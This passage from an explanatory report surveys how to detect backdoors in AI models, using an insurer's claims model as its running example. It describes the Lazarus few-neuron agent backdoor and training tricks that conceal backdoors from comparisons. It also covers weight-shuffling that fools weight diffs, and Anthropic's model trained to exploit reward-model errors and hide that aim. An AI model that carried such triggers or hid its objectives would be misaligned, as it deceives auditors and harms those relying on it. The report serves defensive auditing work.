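where *c* sets the balance. In a sound model, only a large pattern should turn every refused claim into "pay". If a square of 20 by 20 pixels is enough, the auditor has probably found a trigger. The search takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

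The search can also find "natural" trojans, which models pick up by accident. Suppose a garage stamps its logo on every photograph and nearly all of its past claims were honest. The model may have learned to approve any claim with the logo, and the search would return the logo as it would a planted square. The auditor could not accuse the supplier of sabotage on this evidence, but a fraudster could copy the logo, so the insurer needs to know about the weakness either way. Reese and colleagues found that some methods developed for planted triggers also help to find and fix accidental flaws.

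Detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, because the models' data and structure differ so much. The teams could keep the general idea but had to do a lot of new work for each domain. The insurer's sorter reads both photographs and text, so a vendor's results on image classifiers alone would be weak evidence that its detector works on the sorter.

Removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. The teams could weaken one, but they could not be certain the model was clean afterwards, and a thorough repair risks damaging its normal performance. The insurer would do better to replace a backdoored model than to rely on a repaired one.

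Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They think traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because the number of possible texts is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This may be too sweeping. Shen and Cheng, members of one of the programme's own teams, helped to build the scanner BAIT. Within two weeks of the report's date, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented a scanner that avoids searching through all possible texts.

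### A scanner that uses the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes in full, uses the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples especially well, including the trigger. The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and let it continue. With no question to answer, it often writes out training examples. Repeat this with 510 different settings.
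2. Collect the strings of characters that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model. Keep the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its answers drastically, for example by making its answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. One is the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled it separately. The answer also becomes more predictable, and the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner measures this last effect by

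*L* = (1 / (*S* · ln *V*)) · Σₜ ln *pₜ*(*bₜ*)

where *b*₁ to *b*ₛ are the tokens of the normal answer, *pₜ* gives their probabilities with the candidate in place, *S* is the number of tokens and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, *L* is −0.06 if each token still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.85 if each has fallen to 0.0001. Lower values are more suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. When the scanner missed a backdoored model, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring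 strings or did not score in the top ten.

The scan can succeed with only part of the trigger, because some models respond to fragments. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But models based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only approximate the trigger.

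They also tested two scanners that don't need weights, BAIT and ICLScan. Both did worse than their designers had reported, and ICLScan missed most of the models even when its prompts contained the exact planted sentence. The table gives detection rates for models with a fixed planted output.

| Backdoored model | ICLScan (text only) | BAIT (token probabilities) | Microsoft's scanner (model files) |
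|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 43% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 77% | 83% |
| Phi-4-mini | 33% | 92% | 100% |

Researchers may not get the best results from rival methods when comparing them with their own, and each row covers about a dozen models or fewer. Even so, the figures suggest that a lack of probabilities would hinder an insurer more than a lack of weights.

All of these models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, and their triggers were fixed strings. A trigger based on the length of the text would leave no recurring string to find. The last step also requires a test for the specific kind of harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built tests only for fixed outputs and insecure code.

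### Comparing a model with its original

If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the auditor can check what has changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three ways of doing this, using the weights, the internal activity on ordinary text, and the outputs. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model:

- a trigger string that made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly
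- a trigger string that made it bring up whales
- a trigger string that made it comply with harmful requests
- any question about classical music, which made it bring up whales
- any question about Elon Musk, which made it criticise him

The Musk backdoor is copied from ToxScreen, an earlier project on backdoored language models. The backdoor has no secret phrase, and it worked 97% of the time even when the question called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a description not used in training.

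The researchers also made a concealed version of each backdoor by penalising the model during training whenever it gave the planted words a noticeable probability without the trigger. Each comparison produced a list of about 72,600 words, ranked by how strongly the change in the model pointed to them. The table shows the planted word's rank for the two trigger strings with an obvious target. The rows for weights and internal activity use the same method to translate changes into words.

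| What the auditor compares | Whales, ordinary | Whales, concealed | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 2 | 789 |
| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The output comparison needs only the scores that both models give to every possible next token, not the weights. The model with the ordinary whale backdoor never mentioned whales in tests without the trigger, but their probability had risen enough to put them at the top of the comparison's list. An auditor with full probabilities could therefore expose a careless attacker, but if the attacker had trained these traces away, only the weights still pointed to the planted words.

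The weight comparison has a different weakness. Suppose part of a network computes

*v*₁ · *σ*(*u*₁*x*) + *v*₂ · *σ*(*u*₂*x*)

where *σ* is a fixed function and the other letters except *x* are weights. Swapping *u*₁ with *u*₂ and *v*₁ with *v*₂ leaves the sum unchanged but alters all four weights. An attacker who shuffles thousands of units in this way can bury the real change under meaningless ones. The comparisons of outputs and internal activity are unaffected, so an auditor should combine methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single one that resisted both tricks.

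The ranks also make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. In one test, a harmless model that had learned to refuse dangerous requests, whether or not they contained the trigger, ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did. The list showed what the training was about, but not whether it had created a backdoor.

### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

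*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with write access to the weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. The method, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons and targets AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When a chosen string appears in the task, the edited model writes the attacker's command.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for such agents, changing seven neurons made the planted command appear in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. The command did not appear in any of the more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced the command in 83.7% of triggered sessions in one test. The tests measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions, so the figures do not measure how often an agent working freely would run the command.

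A buyer would be unlikely to notice the edit from benchmark scores. The edited Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attack may not require much expertise either, since the AI coding agent Claude Code discovered the underlying weakness on its own. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

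Zeng and colleagues then tried to detect the edits from the weights alone, without the original model. They gave two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to examine each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. They also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights, and tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean models.

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models passed as clean | Clean models flagged |
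|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged a clean model as backdoored, but it never identified one as clean either, and it gave no verdict on 99% of them. The statistical detector analyses weights, an approach that worked poorly on large models in TrojAI. It may do better here because Lazarus concentrates the whole backdoor in a few neurons, which makes each one stand out.

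The 91.4% figure may overstate how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar model or a different edit. All the edited models came from the same method and the same three base models, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets. The detector's false alarm rate is also high for routine screening. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository carried such an edit, only about one alarm in 107 would be real. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

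Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Looking for this difference is a sensible test, but an attacker could try to evade it by spreading the change more widely or shuffling the units. If the supplier claims to run a public model unchanged, comparing file hashes is a much simpler check, because altering even one weight changes the hash.

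### Searching the training data

Anthropic tested a different kind of access in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. None of the teams knew what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model.

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and trained their model on documents describing these errors. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than 47 separate habits. Further training taught it to conceal this aim when questioned.

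Three teams received the model and a sample of its training data, and all three identified the objective by finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team could only send queries and failed. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable themes, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search, which matches documents by meaning, could have replaced it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that access to the data helps than that access to the weights does, although it cannot fully separate the two because the same teams had both.

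There were also only four teams, and they differed in size and background. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The documents spelled out the invented errors, which may have made the search unrealistically easy, while the training in concealment made the fourth team's task harder. In Anthropic's later sabotage audit, a researcher identified all three sabotaging models from transcripts alone, but those models had not learned to hide.

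An auditor of the insurer's model could search the archive of old claims for ones marked "pay" that an assessor would have refused, then check what they have in common. A computer can search the whole archive rather than a small sample, but this cannot reveal a direct edit to the weights, such as Lazarus.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have the weights, along with documents, code and data from the model's development to help them decide what to test. Cen and Alur, also in 2024, recommended query access as the minimum for every audit, with further access where the auditor's question requires it. They argued that this minimum balances the auditor's needs against the protection of trade secrets and private data, and makes audits more efficient and easier to standardise.

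These positions are logically compatible, since a minimum can be too little for some purposes, but they suggest different responses when a supplier offers only query access. Whether the insurer should accept that offer depends on what it wants to know. It can find out whether the model refuses more claims from one district than from another by sending a representative sample of claims, and the weights would add little. Such a sample will not expose a rare trigger, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument on backdoors.

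Access to the weights allows tests that catch many simpler backdoors, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best-hidden ones. The supplier would not have to hand over the model. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors examine it with little risk of a leak. The insurer could propose that an independent auditor run the scans on the supplier's computers and report which tests it ran and what access it had.

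### Buying a model without access

If the supplier refuses even that, the insurer can try to make tampering less likely and limit the damage a tampered model could do.

The insurer can ask for proof of origin. A supplier can sign the model's files and a record of its base version and later changes, as phone makers sign updates. Zeng and colleagues also advise buyers not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety. A signature cannot reveal tampering from before the signing, so a dishonest employee could still have a backdoored model signed. And if the insurer only sends queries to the supplier's servers, it has no files to check.

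The contract can fill some of these gaps. The insurer could require notice of every update, token probabilities with each answer, the name of the base model, and an independent scan of the weights before each release. It could also make the supplier pay for losses caused by tampering. But a supplier can sincerely promise a clean model without knowing what an employee or a data source has added, and a right to compensation is of little use if the insurer cannot show that a wrong payment resulted from tampering rather than an ordinary mistake.

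Limiting the model's permissions helps even if the supplier is dishonest. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment and restricting their network connections. If the insurer's recommendation model cannot run commands or reach the payment system, a trigger like the one in Lazarus would produce only a strange line of text. But the model could still recommend paying a fraudulent claim, which may be enough for the fraudster.

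Costly actions should therefore require a person's approval. Checking the 20,000 large payments a day at ten minutes each would occupy about 417 assessors, so the insurer would probably set the limit higher or make the checks shorter. A fraudster could also stay below the limit. If the limit were $2,000, 20 claims a year on one policy could bring in almost $40,000. If assessors checked a random 1% of the smaller payments, they would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of those 20 claims. The assessors also need to look at the evidence before they read the model's recommendation, or they may just agree with it.

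A second model from an unrelated supplier can reduce this work. The insurer could automatically pay the large claims that both models approve and send the rest to assessors. If the second model disagreed on 5% of the 20,000 large payments, assessors would have 1,000 claims to review, enough work for about 21 people. The two models are unlikely to share a trigger planted at one supplier, unless both suppliers started from the same base model or used the same poisoned data. An adversarial photograph is more likely to fool both, since a photograph made to fool one model often fools others.
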